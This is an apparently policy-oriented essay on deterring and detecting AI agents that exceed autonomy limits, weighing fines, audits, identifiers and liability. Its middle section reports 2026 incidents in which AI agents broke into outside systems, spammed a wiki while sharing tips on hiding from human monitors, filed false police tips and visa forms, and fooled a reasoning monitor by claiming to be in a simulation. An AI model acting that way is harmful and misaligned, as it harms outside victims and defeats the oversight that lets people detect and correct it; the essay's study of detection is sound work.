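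In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguished two kinds of payment, which he named prices and sanctions. In Living Economics' summary, a price is payment for doing something permitted, while a sanction is punishment for doing something forbidden. A price depends only on the harm, but a sanction also rises with intent and repetition. Most judges treat a parking fine as a price and rarely increase it for repeat offenders, but they treat the penalty for drunk driving as a sanction and readily increase it.

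Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, sees the main attraction of liability as putting a price on harm. In his example, sparks from a steam train sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. A railway that has to pay for the fires will keep running only if the trains are worth more than the crops, whereas a ban would stop the trains either way. Wentworth opposes punitive damages for AI companies because he thinks they work like bans, though he allows a possible exception where harm is common and few victims claim. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier fits that exception, since it only raises damages to what the injurer would have paid if every victim had sued.

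Some breaches of an autonomy limit should carry a price, and others a sanction. Prices work well when officials know the harm and firms know the benefit. A manager probably knows better than a legislator whether it is worth checking every $51,000 order for printer paper, and a fee for each unapproved order would let the manager decide. Sanctions work better when people broadly agree on what conduct is acceptable. Few people think a firm should be able to buy the right to let an agent break into other companies' computers.

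If lawmakers do want a sanction, they have to base it on what the firm gains from the violation, which they may not know. A fixed fine of $100 million might deter Marlow but have little effect on a frontier developer that hopes to win a race. Lawmakers could instead confiscate the profit from the violation and add a penalty, though if detection is rare they would need to take a multiple of the profit. Or they could have officials order the firm to stop and penalize it if it disobeys, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. Officials would be checking whether the firm had obeyed, so a firm that disobeyed would probably be caught, and the fine wouldn't need a large multiplier.

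Even when a penalty is called a sanction, a firm can treat it as a price by multiplying the fine by the chance of getting caught and comparing the result with its profit. But Living Economics points out that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable penalty, so choosing the right standard may matter more than the exact size of the fine. This seems plausible for ordinary businesses that employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, but it is less reassuring about the few companies with the most to gain from breaking the standard.

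### What crime studies show

Criminologists have mostly found that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in 2013 and later restated his conclusions. On severity, Nagin's *Deterrence* relies mainly on a few studies that separate the effect of a threatened sentence from other influences on crime.

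One study examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The effect is real but small for such a severe threat. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that exposed felons to much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall noticeably when teenagers turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts.

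The evidence that likelier detection deters crime includes a randomized trial in Minneapolis, where police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the city's worst crime spots and left patrols at others unchanged. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% at the places with extra patrols. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers of Nagin's review, concludes that even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who think they will probably get away with it.

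Nagin's distinction between two kinds of police work is more troubling for after-the-fact enforcement. Officers can deter crime as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages people from offending, or by catching offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels, and that better investigation probably adds little to the risk of arrest. An enforcer who waits for incidents can deter only by catching offenders afterwards.

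But burglars don't leave a settings history like the one that proved Marlow's breach. Police presence also prevents some kinds of crime more than others. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which is closer to a business offence, was less affected.

Nagin's findings on severity need a similar qualification because they concern increases in sentences that were already long. He suspects that the first increments of punishment deter much more than later ones. In one randomized trial he cites, the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines. Most firms currently face no penalty for running an agent unsupervised, so his review is a better argument against raising a fine from $400 million to $4 billion than against introducing one of $40 million.

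### What studies of organisations show

By contrast, an experiment by the economist Lana Friesen found that a heavier penalty deterred more than an equivalent increase in the probability of punishment (Friesen 2012, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*). According to her working paper (Friesen 2009), 139 students at the University of Queensland chose in each of 30 rounds whether to pay to comply with a regulation or to risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the chance of inspection and the size of the fine while keeping the expected fine the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the mix of the two.

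The result is what Becker's model predicts for people who dislike risk. Friesen measured the students' attitudes to risk beforehand with a series of lotteries, and 83% were risk-averse. The choice of rounds may also have made severity look more effective. In 16 of the 26 rounds that involved uncertainty, complying cost more than the expected fine, so in theory only risk-averse students would switch to complying. In an earlier experiment that Friesen cites, students responded more to the size of a fine, while prisoners responded more to the chance of detection.

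It is unclear whether the people who run AI companies are more like the students or the prisoners. Start-up founders have chosen work in which they will probably fail but might become billionaires, which suggests a taste for risk. A bank's compliance department is presumably more cautious. Friesen's students also knew the exact chance of an inspection and could pay any fine out of the money they had just earned, whereas real firms don't know the chance and often don't know where the money would come from.

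The limited data on regulated firms don't clearly favour detection over heavier penalties. Friesen describes a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward of water pollution, in which fines during the previous year deterred factories more than inspections did. However, other factories also learn from a fine that the regulator is watching, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate severity from certainty. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* still says the usual lesson holds for companies, that likelier punishment matters far more than larger fines, though it acknowledges that much of the research on individual crime is inconclusive.

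Air pollution provides better evidence that organisations respond to being monitored. Many American monitoring stations record fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. The penalties were the same on all six days, so the difference came from the monitoring.

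The effect seems to involve both companies and officials. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports on a separate analysis by the agency's inspector general. When monitors that normally recorded every day went offline, soot rose by about 4%, and at sites that recorded every third day it rose by 9%. Some of that increase might have come from storms or fires that both dirtied the air and disabled the monitors.

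A firm would need only a few seconds to switch on an agent's approval step for an inspection, and a few more to switch it off afterwards, whereas a factory needs some effort to run cleaner every sixth day. Announced inspections would therefore be almost useless against a deliberate violator unless the inspector could also read the settings history for the days between inspections.

Even the history is reliable only if the firm records it honestly. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments stopped measuring pollution when they expected bad results. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A law that relies on firms' own logs should treat a gap at a time convenient for the firm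 as a violation in itself.

The evidence on inspecting firms that comes closest to a clean experiment is from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

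This shows that inspections can prevent harm at an acceptable cost to business, but not that they work better than larger fines, because the firms in both groups faced the same penalties. Inspectors may also have helped by pointing out hazards that nobody had noticed. An inspector could likewise point out a missing approval step, but would have a harder time spotting that an agent has learned to split a large order into several small ones.

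### Deliberate and accidental violations

Becker's formula describes someone who decides to break the law. When an agent exceeds an autonomy limit against its developer's wishes, the developer has decided only how much to spend on preventing violations, and the penalty can influence that amount.

For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of breaking its limit in a given year. Basic controls cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4%, while extensive controls cost $10 million and cut it to 2%. Nobody knows how to reduce it further. The authorities again catch 5% of violations. The table shows the developer's expected total cost, including the controls.

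| Controls | Chance of a violation | Expected cost with a $400 million penalty | Expected cost with a $4 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Basic | 4% | $2.8 million | $10 million |
| Extensive | 2% | $10.4 million | $14 million |

A penalty of just over $400 million deterred a deliberate violator from taking a $20 million gain. Facing the same penalty here, the developer doesn't buy even basic controls. An accidental violator discounts the penalty twice, because the violation might never happen and might go unnoticed if it does. With a $4 billion penalty, the developer buys basic controls. With $10 billion, it buys extensive ones, and the agent still breaks the limit in one year in fifty on average. A heavier penalty could prevent more violations only if it led the developer to restrict the agent, withdraw it or look for better controls.

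If the authorities caught half of all violations instead of 5%, a $400 million penalty would have the same effect on this developer as the $4 billion one, and more companies could afford it. Detection also lets accidental violators learn that they have a problem, which no penalty can do. The prospect of a larger fine might have made OpenAI's staff look harder at the warning they misread in May 2026, but it would have helped more to have someone who recognised it.

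Marlow's case falls in between. The tired manager broke the limit on purpose, but he probably never thought about penalties. Becker notes that impulsive offenders respond less to punishment. To Marlow's owners, who may have wanted him to obey, his decision was much like an accident. A heavy penalty could still persuade them to lock the switch or require a second person's consent to change it.

The law can treat accidental and deliberate violations differently. American courts already consider whether the harm came from "intentional malice, trickery, or deceit, or mere accident" when deciding whether punitive damages are excessive. A sensible schedule might base the penalty for accidental violations on the harm and the chance of detection, and reserve a penalty well above the gain for firms that knowingly broke the limit or carried on after a warning. This would give firms a reason not to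 look for violations, so only those that kept proper records and checked them should get the lower penalty.

### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these studies varied both detection and penalties for firms that use AI. A trial could vary both across three groups of firms. The first might face a 2% chance of an audit each year and a $100,000 penalty, the second a 20% chance and the same penalty, and the third a 2% chance and a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty for breaking the limit would then be $20,000 a year in both the second and third groups. If heavier penalties can replace likelier detection for these firms, as Becker's model predicts, violations should fall by about the same amount in those two groups. If about 20% of firms broke the limit at the start, researchers would need roughly 900 firms in each group to reliably detect a fall to 15%.

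Regulators can choose firms for inspection at random, as California did, but they would struggle to justify fining one firm ten times as much as another for the same breach. A more realistic experiment would raise penalties at different times in different states and randomize audits within each state. Researchers could also survey the managers who decide whether an agent runs unsupervised. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers hypothetical enforcement scenarios to separate the effects of the certainty and severity of punishment. However, managers' answers about a hypothetical $1 million fine may differ from what they do when a queue of actions is waiting for approval.

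Any real trial would also need a way to count violations the authorities missed. Zou used satellites, which measured the air whether or not the monitor on the ground was running. For purchasing agents, the companies that host them could supply anonymous counts of large orders placed without approval, or within a second or two of requesting it. Researchers would have to keep these counts from the enforcers, because firms that expected to be fined based on them would in effect be under continuous surveillance. The trial should also record what each firm spent on controls and how often its agent broke the limit without anyone intending it, since a penalty that stopped every deliberate violation might leave the number of accidental ones almost unchanged.

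## Whether violations would come to light and be traced

The probability that a violation is detected and sanctioned is the product of the probabilities of several steps, so it can be very low even if each step succeeds at least half the time. When the authorities wait for incidents, a violation must first have an effect that someone could notice, and someone must then report that effect. An investigator must recognise that an AI agent caused it by acting without approval, and trace the agent to a firm or a person. The authorities must then impose a sanction.

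The table gives each stage an invented chance of success, assuming that the earlier stages succeeded.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effect | 60% | 60% |
| Report | 50% | 30% |
| Recognition as an AI's act | 50% | 15% |
| Tracing to a party | 70% | 10.5% |
| Sanction | 50% | 5.25% |

With these figures, the authorities punish about one violation in nineteen, so the penalty would have to be about $381 million to deter the $20 million violation from the earlier example.

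Making any one of reporting, recognition or sanctions certain would double the overall chance to 10.5%. Perfect tracing would raise it only to 7.5%, because tracing already works 70% of the time, so improving tracing is the lowest priority if all these improvements cost the same. Raising reporting, recognition and sanctions to 80% each would bring the overall chance to about 22% and cut the necessary penalty to about $93 million. But improvements at the later stages cannot raise the overall chance above 60%, because the other 40% of violations leave nothing to notice.

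An average chance of punishment can also hide large differences between violations. Suppose one in ten violations ends in a visible accident, and the authorities punish half of those and none of the others. They then punish 5% overall, which is the chance a firm faces if it cannot predict accidents. But a developer that breaks the limit only in its internal research, where a visible accident is unlikely, faces almost no chance of punishment, so even a very large fine may not deter it.

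### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted on outside systems without permission. No autonomy limit was in force, but the incidents, like violations of such a limit, had to be discovered and traced before anyone could be held responsible.

In July, Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, and they reported it to law enforcement. But they had not traced it to a particular model, and did not even know whether the model was hosted or one that anyone can download.

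OpenAI gives the rest of the timeline in its technical report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same outside account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. OpenAI made a public disclosure the next day.

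The two companies needed each other's records to make this match quickly. They were also lucky, because the activity that set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alarm, Hugging Face might still have followed the server name to OpenAI, but probably more slowly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier chances that OpenAI also missed. On 27 June, for example, a month after an OpenAI team had first seen the agents' message board, an alert led responders to a test in which agents were using it. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had seen the activity and knew that AI agents were responsible but did not grasp how serious it was, which shows that even the company that holds the logs can fail to recognize a serious incident.

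Another group of OpenAI's agents filled a German programming wiki with messages to one another. The programmer Simon Willison dates their first posts there to 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in one week later that month. Nobody told the public what the agents were until 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, published a report. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

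OpenAI then confirmed its role. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, largely as a research question and had therefore reported it in research publications.

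On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour and a new process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI found all six during training or testing (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

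Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's July disclosure. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic later said that this search had missed some transcripts. Its staff found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

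In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government websites. One Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026)). Claude models also filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when Anthropic found them (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026)). Both happened during tests (Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026)).

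Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular says it told the AI companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

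| Incident | Act | Found | Who found it | Disclosed | Harm | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Exposed credentials and internal data; four private code repositories copied | Model shut down; suit for an injunction; senator's inquiry |
| OpenAI: German wiki | May to July | 2 June, as spam | Moderator, then outside researchers | 4 September | About 17,000 unwanted posts | OpenAI promised disclosure rules |
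| OpenAI: six reports | Preceding months | During training or testing | OpenAI | 16 September | Included an unapproved upload of files | New internal reporting process |
| OpenAI: four reports | Months before disclosure | Months after the act | OpenAI | October | Involved financial, medical and government data | None beyond disclosure |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | By July | Late July | Anthropic | 30 July | Harmful software on 15 outside systems; data copied and deleted | Victims notified; METR investigation |
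| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | Anthropic | After 31 August | Access to outside systems | The same |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | By early October | Anthropic | 9 October | 20 applications, none processed | Tests changed |
| Anthropic: police tip | August or earlier | About two months later | Anthropic | 9 October | False homicide tip | Tests changed; police criticism |
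| Google: three companies | May | By late July | Apparently Irregular | 18 September | Unauthorised access; reportedly no data taken | Victims contacted; tests changed |

### Slow discovery and developers' logs

The incidents took from a few days to about seven months to discover. Hugging Face noticed the agents' intrusion within days because it had a security team. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the January intrusion until August. The one visa application in May evidently did not lead to a fix, since 19 more followed.

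Google also waited about seven weeks to disclose after the date Irregular says it notified the companies. A rule that starts a reporting deadline when a company learns of an incident could have shortened that wait, but not the seven months before Anthropic learned of the January intrusion.

In six of the nine rows, the developer found the incident. An outside testing firm apparently found Google's. In the other two, at Hugging Face and on the wiki, outsiders noticed first, though the wiki's moderator mistook the posts for ordinary spam. Victims may have noticed some of the other incidents but been unable to tell who was responsible. Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic over the tip, but police who receive a bad tip through a web form have little reason to suspect an AI model.

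Most of the tracing depended on the developer's logs. Anthropic identified its four intrusions entirely by searching transcripts, and an outside investigator without those transcripts would have had to start from whatever traces remained on the victims' systems. The wiki is the clearest exception. Outsiders could connect the agents to OpenAI because the wiki's edit history was public and about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" (Fortune (2026)).

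A company that holds the logs can also influence what outsiders examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune (2026)). That left out the warnings of May and June. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Preparing for METR's work also led Anthropic to the January case.

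The sanction stage has had the fewest results, and no regulator appears to have fined anyone for any of these incidents. This is weak evidence of how often authorities would punish violations of an autonomy limit, since they had no such limit to enforce. Still, the 2026 record does not support the 50% in the table.

### The violations nobody found

Nobody can tell from disclosed incidents alone what share of all incidents came to light, because the total is unknown. If companies have disclosed 20 incidents, those could be 80% of 25 incidents or 1% of 2,000.

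The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. In late July, Anthropic went from no known intrusions of this type to three in little more than a week, because it had started searching. After the wiki report, other researchers looked for traces of OpenAI's agents and found them on 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026). A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also used four accounts on other services, and that it had found a few more cases from other tests. The run of disclosures in the autumn might therefore reflect more misbehaviour, more searching, or both.

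Conspicuous incidents are also overrepresented among known incidents. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the agents' 17,000 posts were easy to notice. If they had left 17 messages on a busy forum, a moderator might have deleted them without investigating, or never seen them.

The delays have the same bias, since they come only from incidents that someone eventually found. If half of all violations came to light after an average of three months and the other half never did, the known cases would suggest an average delay of three months and would not reveal that the other half existed.

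The most thorough search so far is Anthropic's second one, which covered 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known intrusions again and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that those records contain few undiscovered intrusions of the same type. It is weaker evidence about other misconduct, such as the visa applications and the police tip, which involved public web forms that anyone can use.

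A transcript can also mislead the AI reviewing it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the first three intrusions. They missed the most worrying one, in which the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A search that relies on such a monitor would miss other cases for the same reason, and the company might then sincerely report that it had found nothing.

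All these incidents also involve large developers, and most occurred in training or tests that left detailed transcripts. They provide almost no evidence about firms like Marlow Solvents, which have no security researchers on staff and no reason to search their records. The detection rate for ordinary deployers could be much lower. But forty truckloads of solvent are easier to see than a visa form, so the rate could be higher for the violations that matter most to the deployers' neighbours.

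### Several firms, unknown users and open models

Tracing an incident to a group of firms doesn't show which of them broke the rule. In the Gemini case, Google built the model and Irregular ran the test. The model was supposed to have no internet access but did, and its target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. A source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run.

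Irregular acknowledged that the same problems on its side had led to incidents with other companies' models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* therefore treats the incidents as a failure in the testing supply chain rather than as separate failures of the models. Anthropic accepts that an accidental internet connection made its four incidents possible. But it also found that its models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real, so both Irregular and Anthropic could have prevented the harm.

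Under joint and several liability, a victim would not have to answer that question. A penalty for breaking an autonomy limit is harder to assign, since the state has to show whose duty it was to supervise the agent. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by making one operator responsible for each agent in advance, such as whoever starts the run. The operator could still recover money from a contractor that had left a connection open.

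Naming an operator helps less when agents from different firms work together. Suppose Marlow's agent asks a broker's agent to find storage for forty truckloads, and the broker's agent hires a haulier's agent, which arranges for the drums to be left beside a school. Each firm's log shows an instruction that looks reasonable by itself, and the investigator needs all three logs to see that nobody told the haulier what was in the drums. If each firm is 80% likely to have kept a usable log, she has a 51% chance of getting all three. With six firms, her chance falls to 26%. The Hugging Face attack also involved many agents and two models, but OpenAI ran all of them, so one company could reconstruct what they had done.

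Anonymous users cause a different problem, because a developer can recognise a pattern of misuse and close the accounts without knowing who is involved, but a court needs an identified defendant. In a report on misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) gives internal labels to the groups it has observed abusing AI. Requiring hosts to verify their customers' identities would help, but it would place some burden on people with good reasons for anonymity, and criminals can use stolen identities.

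If the user lives abroad, investigators may trace the violation but fail to impose a sanction because the foreign government won't cooperate. Better logs would not solve this problem. Authorities could order domestic hosts to cut the user off, which might stop the violation but would not punish it.

When a company runs an openly released model on its own machines, the developer has no log of how the model is used. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive data inside the company. A firm that wanted to hide an unsupervised agent would get the same privacy.

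Investigators would then have to rely on records from victims, banks, suppliers and internet providers, or seize the firm's computers. If this reduced the chance of tracing from 70% to 10%, the overall chance of a sanction in the earlier example would fall from 5.25% to 0.75%, and the penalty needed to offset a $20 million gain would rise to about $2.7 billion. But an open model does not always make tracing hard, because other records may still identify who is responsible. The invoice for Marlow's forty truckloads, for example, would have named Marlow whichever model had ordered them.

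### Identifiers, whistleblowers and audits

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's messages or actions that lets other people see that an AI is acting and look up who is responsible for it. The account names on the German wiki worked as accidental identifiers, but only about half of the accounts had such names. Anyone can also call an account "OpenAIResearcher", so a name alone could frame an innocent company.

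A cryptographic signature would make an agent's identifier much harder to forge. The host should add the signature, because an agent that is breaking a rule may omit it. On the wiki, agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Websites could also refuse agents that carry no identifier, but an unlabelled agent can pose as a person. Websites could prevent that only by asking people to prove they are human, which would burden everyone.

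Whistleblower rewards mainly make it more likely that employees will report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. If the same terms applied to a $400 million penalty for breaking an autonomy limit, an employee could receive at least $40 million. That might make up for a lost career, and perhaps for the fall in value of the employee's own shares.

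Rewards would probably have helped with the wiki, where some people at OpenAI knew before the public did. They could not have helped with Anthropic's January intrusion until August, because nobody knew about it before then. A reward that grows with the penalty might tempt an employee to wait while the violation gets worse, so the law should reduce the payment for late reports.

Random audits can find violations that nobody has noticed. An auditor knows whose agent she is examining, so she doesn't need a visible effect, an outside report or tracing. But she can select only from firms she knows about. A business that runs an open model privately might not be on her list unless the law required deployers to register. Audits also expose some law-abiding firms to inspection, although far fewer than continuous surveillance would.

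The next table extends the invented example. Insiders' reports and audits are separate routes to a sanction, and the authorities still punish only half of the violations they can prove. The combined figures are based on the assumption that each route succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Aid | Assumed effect | Overall chance of a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| Agent identifiers | Recognition rises to 80% and tracing to 90% | 11% |
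| Whistleblower rewards | Insiders report 15% of violations | 12% |
| Random audits | Auditors visit 20% of firms and find 90% of their violations | 14% |
| All three | All of the above | 25% |

Audits do best here because they avoid the long chain of stages. The ranking would change if auditors could visit only 5% of firms, or if insiders reported a third of violations. Every route includes the sanction stage, so raising it from 50% to 80% would help them all and lift the combined figure from 25% to about 38%.

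Identifiers and audits are probably more useful than rewards for accidental violations, since employees often don't know that anything has happened. Rewards look better for deliberate violations, because a manager can strip out an identifier or leave a firm off a register but will find it harder to keep every colleague quiet.

### Measuring the detection rate

The most direct way to measure detection is to stage violations and count how many are discovered. Researchers could recruit firms that use purchasing agents and have them place 200 unapproved orders with cooperating suppliers, without telling the enforcers which orders were staged. They would record which stage of enforcement each order reached. If half of the orders were reported but investigators recognised only a tenth of those as an AI's work, training investigators or labelling agents would help more than encouraging further reports.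 The last stage would have to be a mock hearing, since no court should fine a firm for taking part.

If the authorities caught 5% of the 200 violations, the true rate for similar ones would probably be between about 3% and 9%. A single average could hide a high rate for hosted agents and a rate near zero for open ones, so the trial should include separate groups for hosted models, open models and tasks that pass through several firms.

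Researchers can't safely stage every violation to test whether it would be detected. For example, they shouldn't send the police false tips about real murders. Two teams could instead search the same records independently and compare their results. Suppose one team finds 40 violations, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all violations, there were about 100 in total. The teams found 58 between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

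This method fails if both teams tend to find the same conspicuous cases, because the large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. One team should therefore work from developers' transcripts, and the other from victims' records or public traces such as the wiki's edit history.

These measurements would matter most for violations that cause no visible harm. To offset a $20 million gain, the penalty would have to be about $67 million if the authorities caught 30% of such violations, and about $4 billion if they caught 0.5%.

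## Whether violators could pay

Few of the firms that use AI agents could pay a $67 million penalty, and almost none could pay $4 billion. Economists call people and firms "judgment-proof" if they could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such people and firms take too little care even when a court is certain to hold them liable.

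A strictly liable firm that can pay any judgment minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *h* is the harm an accident would cause. But a firm can't lose more than its assets, *y*, so if *y* is less than *h*, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. If its assets are low enough, it spends nothing on care. Above that point, its spending on care rises with its assets until they equal the harm.

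Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a strictly liable firm with $50 million in assets can lose only those assets, so the precaution would cut its expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000. The firm would not spend $2 million to save $250,000. The precaution would more than pay for itself only if the firm had over $400 million in assets.

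A negligence rule works better here, because a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing and so would avoid the full 1% chance of losing its assets.

| Firm's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it buy the $2 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 | $500,000 | No |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Only under negligence |
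| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Yes |

This counts somewhat against the strict liability that Weil and others want, although negligence has the advantage only if courts know about the precaution and treat it as reasonable care.

Poor firms also run too many dangerous agents. If an unsupervised agent earned the $50 million firm $3 million a year, the firm would expect to keep $2.5 million after liability, even though the agent's expected harm would be $10 million a year.

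Fines also can't take more than a firm has. A $400 million fine with a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation worth $20 million if the firm can pay it. A firm with only $50 million would lose $2.5 million on average, however large the fine. The authorities would have to catch more than 40% of violations to deter it, so for poor firms a larger fine can't make up for a low chance of detection.

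### Small firms, hidden users and frontier developers

Marlow Solvents is a typical small deployer. If it is worth $1.2 million, the neighbour whose $3 million workshop burned down will recover less than half his loss. The state will probably collect nothing, because American bankruptcy law generally puts penalties behind victims' claims when a company is liquidated. Still, most mistakes by a small firm's purchasing agent would cost far less than $1.2 million, so liability would work normally for them.

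How much a foreign violator can be made to pay depends on how much of its wealth a court can reach. A company with $10 billion abroad and $5 million in the victim's country may behave as if it had only the $5 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local victims can sue the firm, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe them anything. A court cannot reach an anonymous user's assets unless someone has collected a deposit.

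Frontier developers are much richer, but they could also do much more harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt them, choosing that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. It is less clear that smaller developers could. Much of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff, which creditors can't easily sell, and employees in California are free to leave for a competitor. Trout's 2025 figures put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but that revenue has since grown many times over.

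A developer's owners can lose more than its victims can collect. If a disaster destroyed a company worth $400 billion, victims might recover only $50 billion from the sale of what was left, but the owners would lose all $400 billion. The owners therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than the victims' recovery would suggest. That reason is still too weak if the harm could reach $2 trillion, because the owners would stand to lose only a fifth as much as society.

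### What happened in other hazardous industries

Small firms that escape part of their liability have a cost advantage in dangerous work. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when the law became stricter about hazards that take years to cause disease. It linked the change to a substantial rise in small corporations in risky sectors, and suggested that large companies were spinning off dangerous tasks to protect their assets.

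*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later paper, partly contradicts earlier work. It compares pollution under different state laws and finds that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe overall. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Such comparisons can also mislead, since small firms may have more accidents simply because they have less experience.

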